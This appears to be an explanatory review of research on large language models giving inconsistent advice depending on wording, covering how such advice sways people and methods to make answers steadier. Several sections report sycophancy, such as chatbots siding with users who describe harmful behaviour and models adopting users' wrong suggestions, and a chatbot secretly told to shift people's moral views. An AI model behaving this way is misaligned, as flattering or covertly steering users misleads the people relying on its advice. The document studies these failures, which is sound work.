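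If a model gives conflicting answers to a factual question, the user has good reason to look it up. On a moral question or a close legal case, a conflict may mean only that both sides have good arguments. In either case, consistent answers can still be wrong, because the model may have learned an error. Training a model to be more consistent could remove the conflicts that alert users to an error without correcting it.

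Asking a different model is a better check, but not an independent one. On questions with free-form answers, Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of one Qwen model's consistent errors were also consistent errors of a large Llama model. But on Ding's multiple-choice questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the same wrong option in 10 of the 14 cases where both were wrong, about twice the rate expected by chance.

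## How inconsistent advice affects the people who follow it

Contradictory answers do little harm if nobody acts on them, so Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether such answers could change people's minds. The test used answers from a week earlier, in which ChatGPT had argued both for and against sacrificing one person to save five.

### The trolley experiment

Krügel and colleagues kept six of the answers, three for the sacrifice and three against. They showed each participant a screenshot of one answer, along with one of two dilemmas. In the classic "switch" dilemma, pulling a lever diverts the runaway trolley from five people towards one. In the "bridge" dilemma, the way to save the five is to push a large stranger off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of pulling the lever but disapprove of pushing the stranger.

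Some participants read that the advice came from ChatGPT, and others that it came from a moral adviser. The experiment had 24 conditions, which combined two dilemmas, two directions of advice, two sources and three versions of each answer. The researchers recruited 1,851 US residents. Under a rule registered in advance, they analysed only the 767 (41%) who correctly identified afterwards who had advised them and which side the advice took.

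In both dilemmas, people who had read an argument for the sacrifice approved of it more often than people who had read one against it. In the bridge dilemma, the advice reversed the majority view. Naming ChatGPT as the source made no detectable difference in the switch dilemma (p = 0.62). In the bridge dilemma, advice from ChatGPT seems to have had somewhat less effect than the same text from a moral adviser, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.054).

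Afterwards, 80% of participants said they would have made the same judgment without the advice. Many of them may have been right, since someone who already opposed the push had no reason to change their mind after reading an argument against it. The judgments participants said they would have made on their own are better evidence that they underestimated the influence. The researchers had assigned the advice at random, so these hypothetical judgments should have been about the same whichever answer people had read. Instead, they differed in the direction of the advice, and in three of the four comparisons the gap was at least as large as in the actual judgments. Participants thought other people were easier to sway, with only 67% expecting the other participants to have made the same judgment without advice.

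The analysis left out people who forgot what the advice was, which probably makes the effect look larger than it was, because people who skim advice and ignore it are more likely to forget it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether both kinds of answer changed people's minds or only one did.

The experiment also doesn't show how often ChatGPT contradicted itself, because the six answers were a selection and the researchers didn't report asking any question repeatedly in the same wording. Each participant saw only one answer, so the experiment measured the influence of advice, not of inconsistency. If ChatGPT had always argued against the sacrifice, each reader of that argument would have been swayed just as much. Inconsistency matters here because it means that chance or the wording of the question determines which way people are swayed.

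The 2022 version of ChatGPT is no longer available, but the participants were reacting to a few paragraphs of text, which a newer model could write at least as well. The finding about how the advice affected people may therefore still hold, even if the finding about the chatbot no longer does.

### Which decisions advice changes

*Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas* (Ikeda, 2024) added the missing group that received no advice. In the first study, 111 people in Japan made a series of decisions without advice. In the second, 1,814 others each faced one of four decisions after reading advice attributed to either ChatGPT or an expert. The table shows what people chose without advice and which advice made a difference.

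| Choice | Without advice | Advice from "ChatGPT" | Advice from an "expert" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divert the trolley | 50.5% would | Worked in both directions | Worked in both directions |
| Push the stranger | 22.5% would | No effect | No effect |
| 90,000 yen now, or 100,000 in a year | 50.5% chose now | Worked only for waiting | Worked in both directions |
| Male surgeon with 20 years' experience, or female with 30 | 21.6% chose the man | Worked only for the man | Worked only for the man |

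Ikeda suggests that logical arguments have little effect on choices driven by negative feelings, such as horror at pushing someone to their death. For the surgeons, a simpler explanation is that nearly four in five people already preferred the more experienced woman, so advice in her favour could change fewer people's choices.

The bridge result contradicts the earlier experiment, in which advice reversed the majority. The participants in the two experiments came from different countries and read different texts. Ikeda also reports no rule for excluding people who had forgotten the advice, and including them would dilute any effect.

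Ikeda asked GPT-4 to argue for each option, so the model in this study did not contradict itself, despite the paper's title. Ikeda then chose arguments that eight students had rated as similarly persuasive. The group without advice was small, so its percentages could be off by about nine points in either direction, and it took part three weeks before the others.

People who said they found decisions difficult were more likely to report that the advice had changed their choice, but trust in AI made no detectable difference. Both findings depend on people knowing what they would have chosen without advice, and the trolley experiment gives reason to doubt that they do.

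Wolff (2026), in *What Should (A)I Do?*, found a similar limit across nine life-and-death dilemmas. Advice to respect a moral rule made people more likely to do so, but advice to break it for the greater good had little effect. In everyday dilemmas, advice to act selfishly and advice to act unselfishly both swayed people. People who had already decided often changed their minds when the advice opposed their decision, and human and AI advice had about the same effect throughout.

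### Reasons add little

In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), later published in a journal as *Justification optional*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl tested whether people need reasons to follow a chatbot's advice. The 1,269 participants accepted a bare recommendation as readily as one with reasons, whether it came from ChatGPT or a moral adviser. The researchers suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma.

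*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) found much the same with everyday problems. In one, a man has agreed to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. In the first study, people who read selfish advice gave answers 13 to 15 points more selfish, on a 100-point scale, than people who read unselfish advice. It made no difference whether the advice was labelled as coming from GPT-4o or from a philosopher with a doctorate.

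In the second study, 490 people first asked a chatbot their own questions. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice. When one person asked about lazy teammates, it recommended daily interpretive dance and potted plants. Everyone then saw sensible-looking advice about the laptop or a similar problem. People rated the absurd chatbot as much less trustworthy, but its later advice still influenced their answers. Opposite advice moved people's answers about 24 points apart if the chatbot had been useful before and 29 points apart if it had been absurd, a difference that could be due to chance.

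A third study, of 663 people, varied only the reasons given for the advice. Selfish advice with no reasons moved answers 7 points in the selfish direction, and adding good reasons had no detectable further effect. Absurd reasons, such as a prophecy by fortune-telling squirrels, moved answers 7 points in the opposite direction. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether advice seems good enough and follow it if it does.

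Such a check can catch nonsense but not inconsistency, because two opposing answers may each look sensible. A legal expert found this when reading pairs of contradictory opinions on the same court case. The second study also suggests that users who caught a chatbot in a contradiction once would not be much more careful the next time, though nobody tested contradictions directly.

These experiments did not use current models. Where the researchers name the model, it is GPT-4o from 2024 or an older model. It is unknown whether people, after years of using chatbots, defer more or less to those of late 2026.

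### From one answer to a decision

The argument for concern about inconsistent advice has four steps:

1. A different wording of the user's question would have led to a different answer.
2. The user asks once and gets one answer, often a confident one.
3. Nothing in that answer reveals that another wording would have led elsewhere.
4. The user acts on it.

Good evidence shows that rewording a question can change a model's answer. How often this happens depends heavily on the model and the question, and some of the change occurs even when the question is repeated word for word.

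Users plausibly ask only once, but this is less well documented. Conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of chatbot conversations, average two turns, according to *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024). So most exchanges are short, but the figure doesn't show how often people open a new chat and ask again.

Chatbots usually give a single answer. In *One vs. Many* (2024), a study of 252 people, participants who saw several passages that disagreed thought the AI was less capable but understood the information better. Showing only one answer therefore hides disagreement that people can use. It also makes the product look better, so companies may have little reason to show more.

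In *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Of those who discussed their health, career or relationships, about 75% said two to three weeks later that they had followed its advice. The share was still above 60% when the advice was consequential, hard to reverse or time-consuming.

But 59.5% of a control group who had chatted about their hobbies also said they had followed the chatbot's advice. Some of the 75% probably said yes because people readily say yes to such a question, or because the advice was so easy that they would have done it anyway. Luettgau and colleagues relied on participants' reports and did not observe their behavior.

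Saying they distrust AI seems to give people little protection from its advice. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes four studies, with over 2,600 participants, in which people trusted human moral advisers more than artificial ones. Yet in the laptop study, people also rated the human adviser as more reliable but followed both advisers equally.

The influence may also last. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, had 53 people rate the immorality of various acts from 1 to 9, then discuss them with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their ratings. When it argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. The chatbot always argued towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift that way when people rate something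 again, but Teng and colleagues say further analysis ruled this out as the explanation. Because the chatbot was instructed to persuade, the study is weak evidence about chatbots whose answers merely vary from day to day.

None of these experiments tracked the whole process, from two people describing the same problem in their own words to what each of them did. Multiplying two rates gives a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose rewording reverses a model's advice on 10% of questions of a certain kind, and reversing the advice changes what 30% of people do. Wording would then determine 3% of decisions on those questions. That is a small risk for any one user, but across a billion users it adds up to a lot of decisions.

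The risk is probably higher on close questions, where a model reverses its answer more easily and people may be less sure of their own view. Ikeda's results partly fit this, since advice moved people in both directions only on the two choices where they had split evenly.

### People who write differently

How people word their questions depends on their habits and background, so wording can repeatedly lead to worse advice for the same people. Someone who writes in a second language, or who tells long stories, will do so every time.

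Suppose a model gives good advice under 90% of wordings. If everyone's wording varies freely, everyone gets bad advice one time in ten. If a tenth of users always use wordings that the model handles badly, they get bad advice every time and the rest never do. The average is 90% in both cases, so someone who sees only the average accuracy over paraphrases can't tell which case applies.

The medical tests give some reason to worry, because small models made more mistakes when cases were retold in patients' voices, and typos and stray spaces changed the advice of GPT-4-era models. The evidence on financial advice is more mixed. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following such advice would bring people's saving and spending closer to the recommendations of standard economic models, but that the advice reflects "biases tied to user inputs". Inputs contain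 facts as well as wording, so this finding alone does not establish that people in the same position get different advice.

A model may sometimes even reduce the disadvantage of asking badly, by bringing up essentials that the user doesn't know to ask about. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes research in which people wrote their own financial prompts. The AI mentioned liquidity (keeping money within easy reach) in 83% of its responses, though only 6% of users had raised it.

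A model can fairly use shorter words with someone who writes simply, as long as it recommends the same thing. It is unfair when two people with the same symptoms or debts get different recommendations because one of them writes like a professional. This is worse than random inconsistency of the same size, because the same people lose out each time and have no way of noticing.

### Rewording until the answer suits

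Users can also take advantage of inconsistency. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) gives examples of people who repeated a request almost unchanged because they were unhappy with the reply. One asked for prompts to design a phone wallpaper, then asked again with the word "Best" added. This is harmless for wallpaper, but someone who wants permission to skip a medical check-up or break a promise can also keep rephrasing the question to get it.

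If the desired answer appears under one wording in five, and each attempt is independent, a user has a 67% chance of seeing it within five attempts (1 − 0.8⁵) and an 89% chance within ten. Leading questions would make it appear sooner. A user who keeps rephrasing until the answer is yes learns nothing from that yes, because the search would have ended the same way whatever the merits of the case. Only the number of noes before it is evidence of which answer the model tends to give.

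*Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) notes that models tend to go along with the assumptions in a prompt, but that little research has examined how much users exploit this to confirm what they already believe.

Many users may get the answer they want without rephrasing their question. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) covers a study in *Science* in which chatbots tended to side with people who asked about personal matters, even when they described harmful or illegal behaviour. The study's lead researcher, Myra Cheng, said that AI advice by default "does not tell people that they're wrong". The study was published in March 2026, before the newest models came out. A model that immediately agreed with every user would score well on some tests of consistency and still give bad advice.

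Asking again in other words is also a sensible way to check an answer, if the user decides beforehand to ask, say, three times and weighs all three answers. A user who discards the unwelcome answers learns nothing from the check.

### Compared with human advisers

People are inconsistent too. In the survey comparison described earlier, they gave matching answers to reworded questions about 85% of the time, less often than the models did. A friend may also give different answers on different days.

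A chatbot's inconsistencies may differ in kind from a friend's, however. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes research on moral dilemmas in which models, unlike people, were systematically biased towards answering "yes" or towards answering "no". Users can allow for a friend's moods because they know the friend, but few would guess that it matters whether they ask a chatbot "Should I stay?" or "Should I leave?" A friend may also remember last week's advice and explain the change, whereas a chatbot in a new conversation may have no record of it.

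One model advises far more people than any friend does, which makes its accuracy more important. It makes consistency more important only to the extent that consistency comes with accuracy. A consistently wrong model would mislead all of its users in the same direction, while an inconsistent one would give at least some of them the right answer.

A model's advice can also be better than the alternative, even if it sometimes varies. In *When AI Gives Advice*, experts ranked advice from language models above the most popular replies on Reddit. Scientific American's *Please Don’t Take Moral Advice from ChatGPT* cites a study in which people found a model's responses to moral quandaries more trustworthy than those of the *New York Times* ethics columnist Kwame Anthony Appiah. These raters judged the answers as written and did not check whether rewording the question would have reversed them.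 Even so, someone who could otherwise only ask an internet forum may do better with an inconsistent model. Whether acting on the advice helps is less certain, since Luettgau and colleagues found no lasting gain in well-being compared with chatting about hobbies.

### When several answers are defensible

A second objection is that many questions have no single right answer for a chatbot to give consistently. If two job offers are equally good, a person who follows a chatbot's arbitrary choice loses nothing, and may be glad to stop agonising. The objection seems right for decisions like this, which mainly affect the person asking.

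Inconsistent advice is harder to defend when somebody else bears the consequences. If a nephew promises his uncle a laptop and then breaks his word on a chatbot's advice, the uncle has an interest in why, and "the chatbot happened to say so" is a poor reason even if a good one exists. A confident answer also misleads the user about how close the question is. Someone who knew that the opposite answer was nearly as likely might think for longer or ask another person.

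Some therefore prefer an adviser that sets out both sides. Krügel and colleagues propose that chatbots decline to take a moral stance and, ideally, offer arguments for and against. Pablo Haya, a computational linguist who commented on the experiment in Science Media Centre Spain's *Reaction* (2023), also recommends that users ask for arguments for both sides. Two such answers can be consistent with each other even if neither gives a verdict.

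Some evidence suggests that seeing both sides helps. When Wolff showed people conflicting advice from an AI and a human at the same time, they chose based on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed, and did not generally prefer either source. But advice may have seemed helpful partly because it was what people wanted to hear, and the study did not test giving them one even-handed answer.

An even-handed answer can also depend on wording, for example if the model gives stronger arguments for whichever side the user mentioned first. Krügel and colleagues add that a chatbot may not recognise an everyday dilemma as one and may give a verdict instead. On a question of fact, balance can be a mistake. Someone who asks whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat needs to hear that it may not be, and a plain no would be better than a list of arguments for eating it.

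## Ways to make answers more consistent

### When the model answers

The most direct remedy is to have the model answer several wordings of each question and show the user only the most common answer. Suppose a company uses five wordings of a yes-or-no question, and each answer is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is then right 84% of the time, and two users who each see a majority answer get opposite ones 27% of the time instead of 42%. If each answer is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 32% of the time, so voting makes the advice more consistent but less accurate. Voting changes nothing at exactly 50% and has little effect near it, where the wording matters most.

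In the experiment by Faghih and colleagues, voting across wordings improved accuracy on school maths problems. The majority answer was more accurate than the average wording for all 13 models, by 2 to 5 points. On the obscure facts in SimpleQA, which most of the models usually got wrong, the difference was about one point at most. The average over all wordings is a fairer comparison than the benchmark's original wording, because users don't type that wording. The majority answer beat the answer to the original wording in only eight of 52 combinations of model and benchmark.

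Voting multiplies the computation required, and it only works if a program can tell which answers match. It also hides how close the vote was, and a user might want to know that the model was split three to two.

In self-paraphrasing, the model writes several rewordings of the question and then answers with all of them in view, using only one reply. Faghih and colleagues tried this on part of SimpleQA, and six of seven models gave more correct answers. The table shows four of the seven. Its last column, calculated from the published figures, leaves out questions the model declined to answer.

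| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Correct when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 39.4 → 41.8% | 50.0 → 50.2% | 10.6 → 8.0% | 44 → 45% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9 → 18.4% | 25.5 → 18.9% | 53.6 → 62.7% | 45 → 49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2 → 12.3% | 39.5 → 68.2% | 51.3 → 19.4% | 19 → 15% |
| Qwen-3 8B | 2.7 → 4.0% | 48.3 → 76.3% | 49.0 → 19.7% | 5 → 5% |

GPT-3.5 declined to answer far less often, but it gave about nine extra wrong answers for every extra correct one. Someone looking up a drug dose would be better off with a model that declined. GPT-4o was the only model to give fewer correct answers, but it became more cautious and was right more often when it answered. Only GPT-4.1 improved with little downside, and its gain was small. These figures measure accuracy, so they don't show whether two users who word the same question differently would get the same answer more often.

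In *Improving Consistency in Large Language Models through Chain of Guidance*, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2025) replace the vote with a multiple-choice question. GPT-4 first rewrites the question in four ways, for example with synonyms or a new sentence structure. The model being tested answers every version and shortens each answer to a word or two. It is then given the short answers as a list, with "don't know" as the last option, and picks the best one for each version. On TruthfulQA, a score from 0 to 100 for how well the answers agree in meaning rose from 48 to 90 for GPT-4 and from 22 to 48 for Llama 2 7B.

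Part of that rise comes from the format, since short answers from a common list match more easily than free-form sentences. All versions of a question also shared the same list. Two people asking in separate conversations would each start a new list, so their final answers could still differ. The method as described also puts the original, correct answer among the options. That is possible when making training data from a benchmark, but a user's new question has no answer key. With four rewordings, a single question takes about 15 requests to the model.

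A different approach is to remove distracting wording before the model answers. Singh and colleagues found that small models diagnosed illnesses less accurately from patients' own accounts than from clinical ones, and compared several ways to close the gap. The most successful method has the model restate the patient's account as a doctor's case summary, then answer from the summary alone. Another has the model fill in a form with fixed fields, such as age, symptoms and medications. The table gives average accuracy for the 11 models that could follow these steps.

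| Method | Clinical voice | Patients' voices | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 64.5% | 54.7% | 9.8 points |
| Instruction to ignore the patient's style | 63.2% | 54.7% | 8.5 |
| Reason step by step | 67.6% | 58.6% | 9.0 |
| Reason and ignore the style | 66.3% | 58.7% | 7.7 |
| Fill in a form, then answer | 56.4% | 51.5% | 4.9 |
| Rewrite, then answer | 63.3% | 58.6% | 4.7 |

The size of the gap between answers to clinically worded questions and answers to patients' questions is a poor basis on its own for ranking these methods. The form and rewriting both halve the gap, but rewriting improves the answers patients get, while the form makes them worse and makes the clinical answers much worse. Step-by-step reasoning helps patients as much as rewriting does, but it leaves most of the gap in place because it also improves the clinical answers.

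Rewriting introduces its own mistakes. The summaries kept 81 to 84% of the facts in the patients' accounts, compared with 96% for the clinical versions. About a third gave a numerical age that the patient hadn't stated, typically off by eight years, and many contained an invented vital sign, test result or dose. Each relevant addition lowered the chance of a right answer by about one percentage point. A twelfth model, trained on medical texts, couldn't write usable summaries, and its accuracy fell by 38 percentage points.

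### In training

Developers can instead train a model to do such checks itself. For *RoParQ*, Choi trained three small models on pairs of paraphrased multiple-choice questions. Choi instructed them to restate the question, write a paraphrase and check that they would pick the same option for both. Choi then tested each model on three wordings of every question. The published consistency score is a logarithm. The table converts it back into the typical spread (standard deviation) of accuracy between wordings of one question, in percentage points.

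| Model | Accuracy, general knowledge | Spread | Accuracy, maths | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.1 → 79.8% | 22 → 16 | 73.8 → 68.5% | 26 → 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.7 → 73.5% | 16 → 14 | 34.4 → 40.5% | 15 → 16 |
| Qwen3-4B | 80.2 → 82.1% | 14 → 13 | 94.2 → 95.1% | 4 → 3 |

Llama's consistency improved most, but its maths accuracy fell by five points. The improvement is probably also exaggerated, because Choi built the test from questions that Llama had answered inconsistently before the training. Almost any further training would have changed some of those answers and made a few of them agree. The results for the other two models are more representative, with gains of one or two points and a slight loss for Mistral in maths.

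Ordinary training can produce much of the same effect. Raj and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on consistent answers from GPT-4, which raised its agreement score on TruthfulQA from 22 to 53. The same training without the paraphrasing method raised the score to 50. Models trained for consistency did noticeably worse on school maths.

Google DeepMind's work on consistency training deals with framing, in particular with users who state an opinion. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, first record the model's own answer to a plain question. They then add a remark such as "I like answer A, but what do you think?", where A is wrong, and train the model to give the answer it gave before. In the notation of *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026), training reduces

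−Σ log p(y | x),

where y is the answer to the plain question, x runs over the versions with an added remark, and p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y in reply to x.

After this training, Gemini 2.5 Flash avoided the user's wrong suggestion on 89.2% of test questions, up from 86.0%. The smaller Gemma 3 27B did so on 79.5%, up from 67.8%. Accuracy on plain questions fell by about one percentage point for Gemini and rose by about one for Gemma. A second version of the method, which matches the model's internal activity instead of its words, worked equally well for Gemma but hardly changed Gemini's results.

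The answers used for training have to come from the model itself. When Irpan and colleagues trained Gemini on answers from the much older GPT-3.5, its accuracy on plain questions dropped from 90.3% to 66.4%. But a model that learns from its own answers also keeps its faults. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026), models that were already sycophantic became more so.

Moral questions have no answer key, and training can make a model's verdicts on them steadier without making them better. In a Google DeepMind experiment reported in *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) rewarded a small Gemma 4 model for arguing well. For each of 156 dilemmas from classic novels, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of each of five ethical theories. It then judged its own arguments in pairs, and training made it more likely to write the kind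 that won.

After training, reversing the order of the two options changed the model's verdict in 6.6% of ambiguous cases, down from 14.3%. The model also hedged less when it answered posts from people seeking advice, giving indirect replies to 6.2% of them instead of 25.5%. But it accepted the user's framing of the problem more often (7.5% of posts instead of 5.2%), sided with the narrator about as often as before, and matched fables with their morals slightly less accurately.

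The training did not directly reward steady verdicts. The test changed the order of the options rather than the wording, so the result is not evidence about paraphrases. The model also scored its own acceptance of the user's framing, though a larger model confirmed the rise. Putting four worked examples in the prompt, without any training, cut the order effect to 2.1% but had a similar side effect, raising acceptance of the user's framing to 29%. A model that has to commit to a verdict may take its premises from the question.

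### Ignoring too much

The formula for consistency training doesn't distinguish wrong suggestions from right ones, so a model can satisfy it by ignoring both. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) tested whether that happens in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained two small models with four versions of the method and looked at questions the models got wrong without a hint. Before training, hints at the right answer and hints at another wrong answer each swayed the models more than half the time. Training reduced the effect of both about equally.

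The protection also depended on where the hint appeared. In training, every hint came before the question. When a hint came after the answer options instead, most of the trained models followed it much more often, and when it came at the end of the prompt, two of the four methods removed less than a tenth of its effect. This is a serious gap because many people end a question with their own guess. Using the correct answers to decide what the model should learn didn't help either, since it mostly weakened the training as a whole. These results come from models that answered with a single letter, and larger models that reason first may behave differently.

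The trade-off doesn't depend on this type of training. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) found a correlation of 0.90 among open-weight models between how often they adopt a user's wrong claim and how often they accept useful new information. The study included models with an added instruction not to defer to the user. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly found that methods for making models resist baseless pressure often made them worse at responding to genuine evidence. This may be partly because giving in to pressure and responding to evidence rely on overlapping parts of the network.

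This loss could be serious when people ask for advice. A pharmacist who says the model has the dose wrong is usually worth listening to, and a user who writes "the pain has moved to my left arm" has changed the question. Singh prompts the model to leave out money worries, family pressure and emotion when it rewrites a question. Those details are mostly distractions in an exam question about a diagnosis, but a real patient who can't afford a drug needs a different plan, and one who writes in despair may need the model to respond to that first.

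A useful test therefore has to include cases where the answer should change. Most of the experiments above measured only whether it stayed the same.

### Asking the user

Bakshi and colleagues found that models recommended very different allocations to stocks when a client gave a different answer to one question about risk. They tried several ways to make the advice steadier, including warning the model in the prompt that people's answers to this question are unreliable, and asking the client about the change.

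A test comparing these two methods used the profiles of 200 real households and scripted replies. Each prompt showed the client's earlier answer and a new one that differed by one level on the four-level scale. The adviser always asked the same question about the difference. In one version the client said they had picked the wrong statement, and in another they said the change was deliberate.

| Method | Change in advice after a mistaken answer | Response to a deliberate change, compared with advising at once |
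|---|---|---|
| Advise at once | 33.5 points | 100% |
| Warning that answers are unreliable | 17.8 points | 52% |
| One clarifying question | 1.9 points | 112% |

The warning made the models give less weight to every change, including the real ones. In the main experiment, it also raised the recommended share of stocks from 4% to 22% for clients who had said they would take no financial risk. With the clarifying question, the models almost entirely ignored the mistaken answer but still followed the deliberate one.

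Bakshi and colleagues point out that this is a best case. The researchers supplied the question, the clients replied clearly, and the adviser had an earlier answer on file, which a chatbot often lacks in a new conversation. Putting the question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information, not the exchange. Computing cost only about $60 for 28,000 requests, but a real client would also have to spend time answering.

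Another option is to ask about the same attitude in several ways and average the answers. If one answer has a reliability of r, the average of three comparable answers has a reliability of 3r/(1 + 2r), by a standard formula. Averaging would raise the survey's figure of 0.47 to 0.73. Bakshi and colleagues could not test this because they had no comparable questions. They did add three questions about specific investments, but these mostly made the advice more cautious for everyone.

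A clarifying question helps when the user's meaning is unclear or a fact is missing, but it can't settle a close call once the model has all the facts. Stating the uncertainty can then make two answers more alike. Suppose a model is 55% confident that a user should take a job under one wording of the question, and 48% confident under another. If it gives only a verdict, one user gets a yes and the other a no. If it answers "It's close, but I lean slightly towards taking it" and "It's close, but I lean slightly against it", the two users get almost the same advice.

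A company that wants its model to state uncertainty still needs a way to estimate it. It could ask a question in several wordings and count the model's answers, but that measures how consistent the model is, not how likely it is to be right. A general instruction to be cautious could backfire by pushing everyone towards bland advice, as the warning about unreliable answers did.

Giving arguments for both sides has a similar advantage. But a test that counts only changed verdicts doesn't measure the advantage of either approach. De Kuthy Meurers's model improved by that measure as it stopped hedging.

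### What a user can do

Asking a question without giving one's own view has the most direct support, because researchers have often compared models' answers to the same question with and without the user's opinion. When a user suggested a wrong answer, Gemma 3 27B chose it about a third of the time before consistency training, far more often than it would have by ordinary error.

A question should leave out the user's hunch but include the facts. "My landlord is cheating me out of my deposit, isn't he?" could become "My landlord kept $400 of my $1,000 deposit to repaint after three years. Is that allowed in Ohio?" The question should also include any preferences the advice depends on, such as how much risk an investor will accept. A correct hunch can help a model, so the user can mention it in a second message, after seeing the first answer.

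Asking again works best in a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off, so that the earlier answer can't influence the next one. In tests, answers that stay the same are usually more likely to be right, so asking again is a rough check on facts. However, a single repeat misses many inconsistencies. If a fifth of wordings would reverse the advice and the user got the usual answer first, one more wording has a 20% chance of revealing the problem, and four more have a 59% chance.

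The user can also ask the opposite question in a separate conversation. Someone who asks "Should I accept the offer?" in one chat and "Should I turn down the offer?" in another should get one yes and one no. Two yeses suggest that the model is agreeing with whatever the question proposes, and two noes suggest that it is biased towards "no" or against acting. Either way, the user has learned little about the offer. Naming the alternative, as "turn down" does here, is better than inserting "not", because negation confuses many models.

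Researchers have often asked models opposite questions, most extensively about medical treatments. In the medical tests, most of the conflicting answers would have arisen by chance even without the change in wording, so a user who finds a conflict shouldn't assume that the wording caused it. Those tests measured the models' answers and did not follow people who asked opposite questions to help them make a decision.

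When a story is long or emotional, the user can ask the model to list the facts it will rely on, then correct that list before asking for advice. This adapts Singh's rewriting method, in which the models answered from summaries that nobody had checked. A patient who checked the summary would notice at once if it had their age wrong by eight years.
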